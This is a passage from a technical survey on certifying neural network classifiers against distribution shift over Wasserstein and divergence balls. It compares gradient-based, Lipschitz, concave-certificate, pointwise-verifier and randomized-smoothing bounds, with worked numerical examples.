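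In practice developers search for the maximum by gradient ascent, which changes the input step by step in the direction that raises the objective fastest. Any input it finds gives a lower bound on $\phi_\gamma$, but a certificate needs an upper bound. For example, suppose the input $z$ is a single number and the loss is 0 up to $z = 1$, rises linearly to 1 at $z = 1.1$ and stays there. Two ReLU units can compute this loss. Suppose also that every input under $P$ is 0, the cost is the squared distance and the budget $\rho$ is 0.1. The adversary can move a share $0.1/1.21$ of the inputs to 1.1, so the worst-case risk is 8.3%. The gradient at 0 is zero, so gradient ascent starting there never moves and returns $\phi_\gamma = 0$ for every $\gamma$. The dual then gives a value of zero, which is below the worst-case risk and so is not a valid upper bound.

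The same thing happens with real networks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, attacked leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. AutoAttack, a strong set of pointwise attacks, reduced their average accuracy to 57.66% when it could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The $W_2$ ball of the same radius contains all of these attacks, so the worst-case accuracy over that ball cannot be higher than 57.66%. Yet gradient ascent over the ball with a standard attack loss left accuracy at 79.00%, because it wasted part of the allowed perturbation on images that the network already misclassified. With a loss that ignores those images, accuracy fell to 45.46%. This is still only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, since a better search might lower it further.

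Four methods avoid the exact search. The table compares them on a $W_2$ ball, using the loss $\ell(z) = (1 - \cos z)/2$, which oscillates between 0 and 1. The input $z$ is a single number, and $P$ puts all its probability on $z = 0$.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Always an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst-case risk | 0.061 | 0.708 | |
| Smooth-loss bound, $\gamma = 1/4$ | 0.063 | 1 | yes |
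| Lipschitz bound | 0.25 | 1 | yes |
| First-order gradient estimate | 0 | 0 | no |
| Concave certificate | 0.061 | 0.708 | yes |
| Adversarial score | 0.247 | 0.841 | yes |

### Smooth losses at a high price

In 2017 Sinha and colleagues found a condition under which gradient ascent does reach the true maximum. Suppose the loss is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. With the squared Euclidean cost, the penalty $\gamma\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2$ bends the objective downwards with curvature $2\gamma$ in every direction, and the loss can bend it upwards by at most $L$. If $\gamma > L/2$, the objective is strongly concave and has a single peak. (The paper states the condition as $\gamma \ge L$ because it assumes a cost with a curvature of only 1.)

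Concavity also gives a rigorous upper bound when the ascent stops before reaching the maximum. If the gradient of the objective has length $g$ at the stopping point, the true maximum is at most $g^2/(2(2\gamma - L))$ above the computed value. Adding this amount to each computed value gives a valid certificate.

This method works well only at small radii. At the peak of the penalized loss, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so each input moves a distance of $\lVert \nabla\ell \rVert/(2\gamma)$. The bound is exact when the radius is the root mean square of these distances. Since $\gamma$ must exceed $L/2$, that radius is less than $G/L$, where $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss. At larger radii the bound is still valid but grows by $\gamma$ for each unit increase in the squared radius. In the example, $L = 1/2$, so the limiting value of $\gamma$ is $1/4$. The bound there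 is $r^2/4$, which is nearly exact at a radius of 0.5 but useless at a radius of 2.

The condition rules out several of the specifications discussed so far. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite $L$ exists. The 0-1 loss is also excluded because it jumps, but a developer can certify the cross-entropy instead. On every misclassified input, the network gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$. Dividing the certified cross-entropy by $\log 2$ therefore bounds the failure probability, and a certified value of 0.1 allows at most about 14% failures. The transport cost must also be curved in every direction, which excludes the plain distance behind $W_1$ and the square of the largest pixel change. For the latter, Sinha and colleagues use a heuristic without a guarantee.

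Their main theorem covers a ball around the true population, using a training sample of $n$ inputs. If the loss is bounded by $M$ in absolute value, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{Q} E_Q[\ell] \le \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(z_i) + \epsilon_n(t)$$

for all weights of the network, all budgets $\rho$ and all $\gamma \ge 0$ at once. The sampling term $\epsilon_n(t)$ depends on a covering number, which counts how many functions it takes to approximate every loss that some choice of weights could produce. For a network with $d$ weights, the term is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, with constants that the paper leaves unspecified. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use.

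A bound for a ball around the test sample needs no sampling term, but it doesn't cover the population. If the network is already finished, a simple method does cover the population. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$, and the developer fixes the network and $\gamma$ before drawing $n$ fresh inputs. Then every $\phi_\gamma(z_i)$ also lies between 0 and $M$, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling term of $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 inputs and 99% confidence, this is about $0.015M$, however many weights the network has.

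Sinha and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with a network of three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, using ELU activations, which resemble ReLU but have no kink. They set $\gamma$ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, or about 0.37. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Both this network and the ordinarily trained one reached at least 99% test accuracy, so robust training had little effect on accuracy. The plotted certificate stayed above the worst-case loss they computed on the test images.

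This falls short of a complete certificate for three reasons. The plot omits $\epsilon_n(t)$, so it doesn't show a guarantee for the population. The penalised loss was concave for only 98% of the training images, and for the other 2% gradient ascent gives only a lower bound on $\phi_\gamma$. A developer could replace $\phi_\gamma$ with $M$ for those images, which adds at most $0.02M$, but $M$, the maximum of the cross-entropy, can be large. Finally, Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity approximately, by computing the curvature at each training point, but a function that is concave there may not be concave along the whole search path.

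Concavity fails more often as the radius grows. Halving $\gamma$ to allow larger shifts made it fail on more than 10% of the images, and the paper describes its method as a heuristic in that range.

### The Lipschitz bound

The second route needs no search at all. Let $K$ be a Lipschitz constant of the loss, so that the loss changes by at most $K$ times the distance between any two inputs. With the distance as the cost and $\gamma = K$, no move gains more than it costs. Every input stays in place, $\phi_\gamma$ equals the original loss, and the dual gives

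$$\sup_Q E_Q[\ell] \le E_P[\ell] + Kr.$$

The bound holds for $W_1$, and also for $W_2$ and $W_\infty$, whose balls of the same radius lie inside the $W_1$ ball.

For $W_1$, the bound with the smallest valid $K$ is exact if the loss is convex in the data and the inputs can be any vectors. A convex loss comes arbitrarily close to its steepest slope somewhere far out, and the adversary can move a tiny share of the inputs there. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the adversary may not be able to do this. In Gao and Kleywegt's example, the loss is $\max(0, x - 1)$ and every input is at 0, so the worst-case risk is $r$, which equals the Lipschitz bound. If $x$ cannot exceed 2, the adversary's best move is from 0 to 2, which raises the loss by 1, so the worst-case risk is only $r/2$.

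The loss of a network is rarely convex in its inputs, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* gets around this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It fixes a list of directions and records on which side of each direction an input $x$ lies, which gives an activation pattern of zeros and ones. Two copies of $x$ are then made for each direction, multiplied by the corresponding entry of the pattern. The prediction is linear in this longer vector, so the absolute error is convex in the modified sample $\hat z$, which also includes the label. If $\beta$ is the vector of coefficients, including $-1$ for the label, the worst-case risk over a $W_1$ ball is exactly

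$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \lvert \beta^\top \hat z_j \rvert + r\lVert \beta \rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert \beta \rVert_*$ is the dual norm, the largest change in $\beta^\top \hat z$ per unit of distance.

However, this ball contains distributions of modified samples, and its radius does not carry over to the original inputs. Some distributions in the ball include samples that correspond to no real input, because the copies of $x$ can change independently. A tiny change to $x$ can also switch an entry of the pattern from 0 to 1, which replaces two blocks of zeros with two full copies of $x$ and moves the modified sample a long way. A ball of radius 0.01 around the modified samples therefore may not contain every shift of size 0.01 in the original data.

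For a deep network, it is hard to find a tight bound $K$ on the Lipschitz constant. The usual method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, and the product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and have a true constant of 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

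Even the best possible $K$ is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, although the data may lie where the loss is almost flat. In the one-number example, the slope never exceeds 1/2, so the bound at radius 0.5 is 0.25. This is four times the true worst case, because all the inputs start at the bottom of the curve.

### First-order gradient estimates

The third route uses the slope of the loss at the data instead of the steepest slope anywhere. Bai and colleagues apply the sensitivity result of Bartl and colleagues to neural networks. For a Lipschitz loss and a $W_p$ ball with $p > 1$, the worst-case risk is

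$$E_P[\ell] + r\,\big(E_P\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_*^q\big)^{1/q} + o(r), \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The middle term uses the root mean square size of the gradient for $W_2$ and the average size for $W_\infty$. Computing this term requires only one gradient per image, so the method scales to any network that developers can train.

The term $o(r)$ becomes negligible relative to $r$ as the radius shrinks, but nothing bounds it at a given radius. The estimate is too low where the loss curves upwards and too high where it levels off. In the example, the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is 0 at every radius, even where the true worst-case risk is 0.708.

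Bai and colleagues also turn the estimate into one for accuracy. Let $a$ be the accuracy, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average losses on correctly classified and misclassified images. The overall average loss is $v = a m_1 + (1 - a)m_0$, which gives $a = (m_0 - v)/(m_0 - m_1)$. If a shift hardly changes $m_1$ and $m_0$, a rise in the average loss from $v$ to $v_r$ must come from new misclassifications. The share of the accuracy that survives is then

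$$\frac{m_0 - v_r}{m_0 - v}.$$

For example, an accuracy of 90% with $m_1 = 0.1$ and $m_0 = 2.1$ gives $v = 0.3$. If the gradient estimate of $v_r$ is 0.5, the share of the accuracy that remains is $1.6/1.8$, so the estimated accuracy is $0.9 \times 1.6/1.8 = 0.8$, or 80%.

To prove that this is a lower bound for small radii, Bai and colleagues assume that every distribution in the ball moves the correctly classified images and the misclassified images by distances that become negligible compared with the radius. This assumption seems too strong because it excludes some very ordinary shifts. For example, a shift that moves every image by exactly $r$ without changing any prediction lies in the ball, but it moves both groups by $r$. The theorem may still describe the networks in their experiments well.

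The experiments tested the bounds on all 60 RobustBench networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and all 20 trained against ℓ2 perturbations. For 100 images on WRN-70-16, the largest architecture, AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds, while computing the new lower and upper bounds took 1.46 seconds in total. The bounds tracked the attack results at small radii. At 8/255, however, some of the lower bounds on accuracy were false, because attacks reduced accuracy below them.

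Bai and colleagues call their bounds "certified" in the introduction, but they warn that the results are asymptotic and that users may apply them at radii where they fail. The method does not give developers a way to determine the radius at which the bounds start to fail. The estimates are useful for comparing many networks quickly or finding those that are clearly fragile, but they cannot support a specification that must hold over a stated ball.

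### Concave certificates

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the single slope $K$ with a curve that records how fast the loss can grow with distance. For a sample input $z_i$, the curve is

$$\Delta(z_i, t) = \sup\{\ell(z) - \ell(z_i) : d(z, z_i) \le t\}.$$

Suppose the ball is centred on a sample of $N$ inputs. Chu bounds the gap between the worst-case risk and the average loss from both sides:

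$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sup_{t \ge r} \left(\frac{r}{t}\right)^p \Delta(z_i, t) \;\le\; \sup_Q E_Q[\ell] - E_P[\ell] \;\le\; C(r^p).$$

Here $C$ is the lowest concave function that lies on or above $\max_i \Delta(z_i, s^{1/p})$ for every $s \ge 0$.

The lower bound comes from an attack in which the adversary picks a distance $t \ge r$ for each input and moves a share $(r/t)^p$ of its weight that far, which uses an average budget of at most $r^p$. For the upper bound, moving an input by a distance $d$ raises its loss by at most $C(d^p)$. Since $C$ is concave, the average of $C(d^p)$ is at most $C$ of the average of $d^p$, and that average is at most $r^p$. The proof doesn't require the loss to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz. For example, if the loss is the square root of the prediction error, its slope at zero is infinite, which makes the Lipschitz bound infinite, but the concave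 certificate is finite.

The two bounds can meet and give the exact answer for a single input, as in the cosine example, but they can be far apart when there are many different inputs. In the earlier population, 1% of inputs fail, 4% are at a distance of 0.5 from failure and 95% are at a distance of 2. Over the $W_1$ ball of radius 0.1, the true worst-case failure probability is 9%. The lower bound is 6.6%, because the attack gives every group the same budget per input instead of starting with the inputs closest to failure. The upper bound is 21%, because it treats every non-failing input as if it were only 0.5 from failure.

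Taking the maximum over inputs can make the bound on a failure probability very loose. If a single correctly handled image among 10,000 lies within distance 0.01 of a failure, the upper bound at any radius of 0.01 or more is 100%, even though that image can raise the true worst-case failure probability by at most 0.01 percentage points. The concave certificate is therefore better suited to losses that grow gradually.

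Computing $\Delta$ exactly is no easier than the original problem, since it also requires finding the highest loss within a given distance. Chu therefore introduces the adversarial score, a non-decreasing concave function $F(t)$ that bounds how far the output can change when any input moves by at most $t$. A network's score follows from the scores of its layers. If an input change of $t$ alters the first layer's output by at most $F_1(t)$, it alters the second layer's by at most $F_2(F_1(t))$, and so on. A similar rule covers products of layers, as in attention. Computing the score takes about as much computation as multiplying Lipschitz constants and requires no search over inputs.

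The score improves on the Lipschitz bound only where a layer saturates. A Tanh activation keeps every output between $-1$ and 1, so in the largest-change norm its score for an input change of $t$ is $2\tanh(t/2)$, which never exceeds 2. If a linear layer with a Lipschitz constant of 100 comes before the Tanh, an input change of 0.05 can become a change of 5. The Tanh limits this to 1.97, while the Lipschitz bound stays at 5. At an input change of 0.001, the two bounds are almost equal, at 0.0999 and 0.1. Sigmoid, softmax and normalisation layers also have scores below their Lipschitz bounds. For linear layers, ReLU and cross-entropy, Chu's score equals the Lipschitz bound, so it gives no tighter bound for a ReLU classifier made only of these layers.

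The score must also hold for every possible starting input, so it doesn't use the position of the data. As a result, it gives 0.247 in the example at a radius of 0.5, barely less than the Lipschitz bound, while the concave certificate gives 0.061.

Chu computed the score for one small network, with two layers of 16 Tanh neurons each. The network predicts the shortest travel time to the centre of Madrid from the two coordinates of a road junction, using 1,000 junctions. At radii up to 0.001 the score was clearly below the Lipschitz bound, and during training it fluctuated less than the gradient estimate. The plots don't include the true worst-case risk, so they don't show how loose the score is. The transport cost counts a change of one unit in the recorded travel time as a distance of only 0.0001, so a radius of 0.001 lets the recorded times change by ten units on average.

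A second experiment, on MNIST, measures the gap between training and test accuracy for convolutional networks of different sizes but doesn't compute certificates, so Chu's 2026 certificates cover a smaller network than the one Sinha and colleagues used in 2017. Their MNIST network is the largest in this section for which anyone attempted a guaranteed Wasserstein bound, and its certificate was incomplete. WRN-70-16 is far larger but has only an estimate. The next section covers pointwise verifiers, which offer another way to bound the inner maximum from above.

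### Sets fixed by mean and covariance

Other methods use an ambiguity set that is easier to handle. Kishida (2025) verifies neural networks over the set of all distributions with a given mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices.

Such methods exploit the fact that a quadratic function has the same average under every distribution in the set. If $g(x) = x^\top A x + 2b^\top x + c$ lies on or above the loss at every input, then every $Q$ in the set satisfies

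$$E_Q[\ell] \le E_Q[g] = \operatorname{tr}\big(A(\Sigma + mm^\top)\big) + 2b^\top m + c.$$

The program searches for the $g$ with the lowest average. To keep $g$ above the loss of a ReLU network, it can describe each neuron by quadratic conditions. A neuron with input $u$ and output $y$ satisfies $y \ge 0$, $y \ge u$ and $y(y - u) = 0$. The solver checks a sufficient condition for $g$ to lie above the loss, so the result may be loose but is still an upper bound. The matrices gain a row and a column for every neuron, so large networks require a lot of computation.

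A set of this kind has no radius, so it can exclude nearby distributions and include distant ones. Making every photograph brighter by 0.01 moves the distribution only 0.01 in $W_1$, but it changes the mean and so puts the distribution outside the set. The set also includes distributions with very different shapes. For example, a linear classifier's margin, the amount by which an input is on the correct side of the boundary, might average three standard deviations. If the margin is normally distributed, the failure probability is about 0.13%. Over all distributions with the same mean and variance, it can be as high as 10%. The worst case puts 10% of the inputs exactly on the boundary and gives the rest the same margin, slightly above the average. This two-valued distribution is at the maximum total variation distance from the normal one.

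A $W_2$ ball around $P$ of radius $\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$ contains every distribution $Q$ with the same mean and covariance $\Sigma$ as $P$, because independent draws from $P$ and $Q$ have an average squared distance of $2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$. For photographs this radius is very large, equal to the root mean square distance between two images picked at random from the data.

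## How ball guarantees compare with pointwise and single-distribution guarantees

A pointwise verifier proves that a network makes no mistake within some distance of a given input. Developers can combine many such proofs into a bound on the failure probability over a Wasserstein ball. We need to know which kinds of claim imply which others to understand why this works and what the bound leaves out.

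### Which claims imply which

For a fixed loss $\ell$ and limit $t$, a claim over a ball implies the single-distribution claim about its centre $P$, because the ball contains $P$. At radius zero the two claims are equivalent if the distance is zero only between identical distributions. This condition holds for KL, chi-square, total variation and Hellinger, and for Wasserstein distances built on a metric between inputs. It fails for a Wasserstein distance built on a feature distance that is zero between two different photographs.

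If $\ell(z) \le t$ for every possible input $z$, then averaging over any $Q$ gives $E_Q[\ell] \le t$, so the bound holds over every ball, whatever the distance and radius. For the 0-1 loss, if no input fails, then $q = 0$. But the pointwise bound must cover every input that some $Q$ in the ball could produce. A proof about all images within 0.01 of one photograph of a stop sign therefore gives no guarantee over a ball around the distribution of the whole population.

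The converses fail in general. A failure probability that is within a limit under $P$ can exceed it elsewhere in the ball, and a classifier with $q = 4\%$ still has inputs on which it fails. Divergence balls are an exception to the first of these failures, because $q$ then depends only on $p$ and the radius, so an upper bound on $q$ is equivalent to a stricter bound on $p$. For example, "$q \le 8.1\%$ over the KL ball of radius 0.1" is true exactly when $p \le 1\%$.

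A Wasserstein claim can also become a pointwise one. If the risk limit is zero and the $W_1$ or $W_2$ radius is positive, a single failing input at a finite distance refutes the claim. If the radius is large enough to move the whole population to the worst input, the worst-case risk is the maximum loss. In the earlier 1%/4%/95% example, this happens at a $W_1$ radius of 1.92.

*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) studies the same threshold for a class of models and a ball around a sample of size $n$. Once the radius exceeds a critical value by a margin of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, with high probability at least one model in the class has a worst-case risk equal to its maximum loss, and the paper's generalisation bounds are then vacuous.

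### $W_\infty$ balls and pointwise robustness

In a $W_\infty$ ball of radius $r$, the adversary may move every input, but none further than $r$. The worst-case risk is then an average of pointwise worst cases:

$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,P) \le r} E_Q[\ell] = E_P\Big[\sup_{z:\, d(z,Z) \le r} \ell(z)\Big].$$

Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that $W_\infty(Q,P) \le r$ exactly when some coupling of $P$ and $Q$ keeps paired inputs within $r$ of each other with probability 1. The loss at the input from $Q$ is then at most the largest loss within $r$ of the input from $P$, and averaging over the coupling shows that the left side is no larger than the right. For the other direction, the adversary replaces each input from $P$ with the worst one within $r$, or with one whose loss is arbitrarily close to the worst, and the resulting distribution lies in the ball.

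If $P$ is a finite sample, the right side is the average over the sample points of the worst loss within $r$. For the 0-1 loss, it is the share of inputs that lie within $r$ of a failure. Researchers measure this share when they report accuracy under attacks of a fixed size, and Kuhn and colleagues note that adversarial training of neural networks routinely uses the same worst-case loss. They derive the identity from a transport ball of radius zero whose cost function is zero for moves of up to $r$. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe the pointwise objective as a version of their penalty problem with a hard limit on each move instead of a penalty proportional to its transport cost.

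The identity holds only under some technical conditions. Chu allows transport costs that are not ordinary distances, and then the two sides agree only up to an arbitrarily small increase in the radius. Pydi and Jog show that for some irregular failing sets, the set of inputs within $r$ of a failure is not Borel measurable, so its probability may be undefined.

An easy repair is to count every input whose distance to the failing set is at most $r$, but this can include inputs that the adversary cannot move into failure. For example, if the failing inputs are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the input $-r$ is at distance $r$ from the failing set, but every number in the set is more than $r$ away. None of this matters much for ordinary networks. If their outputs are continuous and ties count as failures, the failing set is closed and the two definitions agree in the usual spaces of pixel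 values.

Even a guarantee over a $W_\infty$ ball is an average over $P$. A worst-case failure probability of 5% means that 95% of inputs from $P$ are safe against every change of size up to $r$, but the guarantee doesn't identify those inputs. If the worst-case failure probability is zero, almost every input from $P$ is safe against all such changes.

A limit of zero on adversarial risk may be impossible to meet, because even the best possible classifier can have a positive risk, as Pydi and Jog observe. In a two-class problem, the risk can be zero only if the inputs of the two classes are at least $2r$ apart. Otherwise an adversary can move an input of each class to the same point between them, where the classifier can return only one label.

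### Why $W_1$ and $W_2$ claims are stronger

At a given radius, the $W_1$ ball contains the $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ balls, so a guarantee over the $W_1$ ball also holds over the other two. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) accordingly calls the usual kind of Wasserstein robustness a stronger notion than adversarial robustness. Bai and colleagues credit Staib and Jegelka with observing that $W_1$ and $W_2$ threats are strictly stronger than pointwise attacks, because the adversary can spread an average budget unevenly over the images.

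Limits on what any classifier can achieve therefore carry over from pointwise attacks to $W_1$ balls. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) makes this argument with a distance that leaves the proportions of labels unchanged.

The term "adversarial risk" is used for both kinds of adversary. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) uses "Wasserstein adversarial risk" for the worst case over a ball of distributions, whereas Pydi and Jog use "adversarial risk" for changes of bounded size to each input. The two risks aren't interchangeable and can even rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A has 5% of its inputs at a distance of 0.05 from failure and the rest at a distance of 2, while classifier B has all its inputs at a distance of 0.3. Neither fails under $P$. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case failure probability over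 the $W_\infty$ ball is 5% for A and 0% for B. Over the $W_1$ ball it is 9.9% for A and 33% for B, because all of B's inputs are fairly close to failure.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, work out what a $W_1$ ball rewards when its centre is a finite sample. For a very small radius, the worst-case failure probability is

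$$q = p + \frac{r}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the distance to failure of the closest correctly handled input. Among classifiers with the lowest error on the sample, the one with the largest $\eta$ is therefore best. The formula applies only while the budget is too small to move the whole weight of any correctly handled input into failure. With 10,000 equally weighted photographs and $\eta = 0.1$, it holds up to a radius of 0.00001, where $q$ is just 0.01 percentage points above $p$. At larger radii, the best classifier is the one with the largest average distance to failure among some fraction of its most vulnerable inputs.

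Divergence balls have no comparable link to pointwise robustness, as Ho-Nguyen and Wright note. The brightening shift is small in $W_\infty$ but infinite in KL. Doubling the frequency of a few failing photographs is small in KL but may require moving probability mass a long way, which would make it large in $W_\infty$. A guarantee over a small KL ball can therefore hold when one over a small $W_\infty$ ball fails, and vice versa.

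### Building a certificate from safe distances

Suppose a verifier proves for each input $x$ that the classifier is correct on every input closer than $R(x)$. Bai and colleagues list several ways to obtain such proofs, including exact solvers, relaxed linear programs and semidefinite programs. Let $k(x)$ be the true cost of turning $x$ into a failure. For $W_1$, $k(x) \ge R(x)$, so $(1 - \gamma k(x))_+ \le (1 - \gamma R(x))_+$. Substituting this into the dual for failure probabilities gives

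$$q \le \min_{\gamma \ge 0}\big\{\gamma\rho + E_P\big[(1 - \gamma R(X))_+\big]\big\}.$$

For $W_2$, the bound uses $R^2$ in place of $R$. An input that the verifier cannot handle gets $R(x) = 0$ and counts as a failure. This loosens the bound but keeps it valid, so an incomplete verifier is good enough. The verifier must use the same distance as the ball. The safe distances cover only changes to the photograph, so if changing the label has a finite cost $\kappa$, the developer should replace $R$ with the smaller of $R$ and $\kappa$.

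Take a classifier for which 95% of inputs have a certified safe distance of 0.5 and the other 5% count as failures. For a $W_1$ radius of 0.02, the objective is

$$0.02\gamma + 0.05 + 0.95\,(1 - 0.5\gamma)_+.$$

The dual objective falls until $\gamma = 2$ and rises afterwards, with a minimum of $0.04 + 0.05 = 9\%$. Moving each unit of probability uses at least 0.5 from the adversary's budget of 0.02, so the adversary can add at most 4 percentage points. At the same radius, the $W_2$ certificate is 5.16% and the $W_\infty$ certificate is 5%.

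These figures assume that we know the distribution of safe distances under $P$. If the developer fixes $\gamma = 2$ in advance, runs the verifier on 10,000 fresh inputs and gets a sample value of 9%, adding the same Hoeffding term gives an upper bound of about 10.5% for the ball around the true population, at 99% confidence.

Many verifiers check only one distance $R$ and report the share of inputs that pass. There is an even shorter argument for this case. If the average move is at most $r$, Markov's inequality says that at most a share $r/R$ of the inputs can move by $R$ or more. Every other failure must come from an input that the verifier did not clear, so

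$$q \le P(\text{not certified to } R) + \frac{r}{R}.$$

This again gives $5\% + 0.02/0.5 = 9\%$. When safe distances vary, the full formula can give a tighter bound. If 85% of inputs are safe up to distance 0.5, 10% up to 0.1 and 5% not at all, the short formula gives 19% with $R = 0.5$ and 25% with $R = 0.1$, while the full formula gives 17%.

In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) prove a bound of this form for sets meant to contain the future path of a moving system. They bound the chance that a path leaves the set when an adversary may perturb it by up to $R$, then add $r/R$ to cover a $W_1$ shift of up to $r$. They tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables, in five runs with 1,000 sampled paths each. On 3,000 paths from a shifted distribution, the observed failure rate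 stayed below the bound for all three set shapes they tried. The shift had a $W_1$ distance of at most 0.0243, so keeping the added term to 5 percentage points would require an $R$ of about 0.49. A larger $R$ shrinks that term, but allowing larger perturbations requires bigger sets or a higher first term.

### Smoothing the model instead of verifying each input

Kumar and colleagues reach a $W_1$ certificate without a safe distance for any input. They change the model so that it adds random noise to each input before classifying it. Let $\bar h(x, y)$ be the probability that the randomised model returns the label $y$ for $x$. When two inputs are close, their noisy versions have similar distributions, and $\bar h$ can differ between the two inputs by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. Suppose a concave, increasing function $\psi$ of the distance between the inputs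 bounds this total variation. Averaging over a coupling of $P$ and $Q$ then gives

$$\big\lvert E_P[\bar h] - E_Q[\bar h] \big\rvert \le E[\psi(d)] \le \psi(E[d]) \le \psi(r).$$

The second inequality holds because $\psi$ is concave.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the Euclidean distance, $\psi(r) = \operatorname{erf}\big(r/(2\sqrt{2}\sigma)\big)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a distribution shift within a $W_1$ radius of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and one within a radius of 0.5 by at most 38. This is in effect a Lipschitz bound whose constant, about $0.4/\sigma$, is set by the noise, so it doesn't require multiplying the layer constants of a deep network. More noise gives a flatter $\psi$ and usually a less accurate model. The guarantee applies only to the randomised model, not to the same model with the noise switched off.

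The method is fast enough for realistic networks. Computing the certificate for ResNet-110, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. Kumar and colleagues say that smoothing methods for individual inputs need roughly as many samples to certify a single image. When the noise matches the expected shift, the certificate can be independent of the radius. For colour shifts, a model that uses one randomly chosen colour channel kept a certified accuracy of 87.1% at every radius, presumably because rescaling and normalising a single channel cancels the shift.

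They also tested an attacker who spends an average budget strategically. For each image, the attacker computed a small change that fooled an undefended network, and applied it only if its size was below a threshold. The undefended network's accuracy fell far below the certified accuracy of the smoothed network. This is good evidence that the certificate is useful, but it doesn't measure how tight the bound is, since the attack and the certificate concern different models.

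### A person who always submits the same input

All these certificates bound an average over a population. They say much less about one person who can choose what to submit. Suppose the classifier fails on a particular photograph, which makes up one in a million inputs under $P$, and someone submits that photograph every time. This person's distribution $Q$ puts all its weight on one input, where the likelihood ratio is $10^6$. Its KL divergence from $P$ is therefore

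$$\log 10^6 \approx 13.8,$$

far outside a ball of radius 0.1. If $P$ has a density, every single input has probability zero and the divergence is infinite.

Enlarging the ball to a radius of 13.8 does not help much. The distribution that draws only failing inputs from $P$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from $P$, so $q = 1$ whenever $p \ge e^{-r}$. At this radius, a claim with any limit below 100% requires $p$ to be under one in a million. To show this at 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about three million inputs without a failure.

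The distances change completely if the same person accounts for only 1% of submissions and the rest still follow $P$.

| Distance from $P$ | Every submission is the chosen photograph | 1% of submissions are |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 13.8 | 0.082 |
| Chi-square | about 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Total variation | almost 1 | 0.01 |
| Hellinger, $H$ | almost 1 | 0.07 |

The mixed population lies inside the KL ball of radius 0.1, and its overall failure probability is at most one percentage point above $p$. A certificate with a 5% limit can therefore be correct even if this person makes the classifier fail every time. The same applies to people with no bad intentions, such as a driver who passes the same confusing junction every day. A fleet operator may be satisfied with the overall rate, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails for this driver.

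Wasserstein balls have the same limitation. The $W_1$ distance from $P$ to the person's distribution is the average distance from an input to the chosen photograph. This distance is infinite if labels cannot change and $P$ contains more than one label. Any ball that contains the person's distribution has a worst-case failure probability of 1.

A $W_\infty$ ball covers a different attacker, who receives an input drawn from $P$ and may change it by up to $r$. If $q = 5\%$, this attacker succeeds on at most 5% of inputs, even though they may perturb every one. But an attacker who can choose the starting photograph can pick one of the vulnerable 5% and succeed every time. Ruling this out requires a pointwise claim that covers every input the attacker could choose.

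### Certainty and testability

A ball claim can be seen as a useful compromise between pointwise and single-distribution claims. It allows a few failures, which a pointwise claim over all inputs does not, and still covers populations that differ from the test data. This suits an operator who is responsible for an overall failure rate and expects the mix of inputs to drift.

A sceptic could object that a ball guarantee gives up the main strength of each alternative. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any particular input, so it is a poor basis for decisions where a single failure is unacceptable. It is also harder to test than a claim about $P$, which a developer can refute with fresh samples from $P$. If a system with a certified failure rate of at most 5% fails on 12% of inputs in use, the certificate may be wrong or the deployment distribution may lie outside the ball. To tell which,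 the developer would also have to measure how far the inputs have shifted.

The objection about certainty seems decisive when people can choose their inputs. The objection about testability is only partly right, because the evidence behind a certificate can often be tested on samples from $P$. Over a divergence ball, the claim about failures reduces to a limit on $p$. Over a Wasserstein ball, anyone can rerun the verifier on fresh inputs and check the distribution of safe distances. These samples cannot show whether the deployment distribution lies inside the ball.

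A developer who has a pointwise verifier should therefore publish the share of inputs certified at each distance, along with any ball certificate. Readers can then compute a certificate for any Wasserstein radius they find plausible. They can't tell how many inputs were certified, or to what distance, from a single figure such as 9% at a radius of 0.02.

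## Balls around scores and trajectories: prediction sets and runtime monitors

The balls so far have mostly contained distributions of whole inputs, such as photographs with thousands of pixel values. But many specifications depend on an input only through one number, such as how badly the correct label fits the network's output. Developers can then draw the ball around the distribution of that number. This distribution is easier to estimate and often shifts less than the input distribution.

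### How distances behave when inputs become scores

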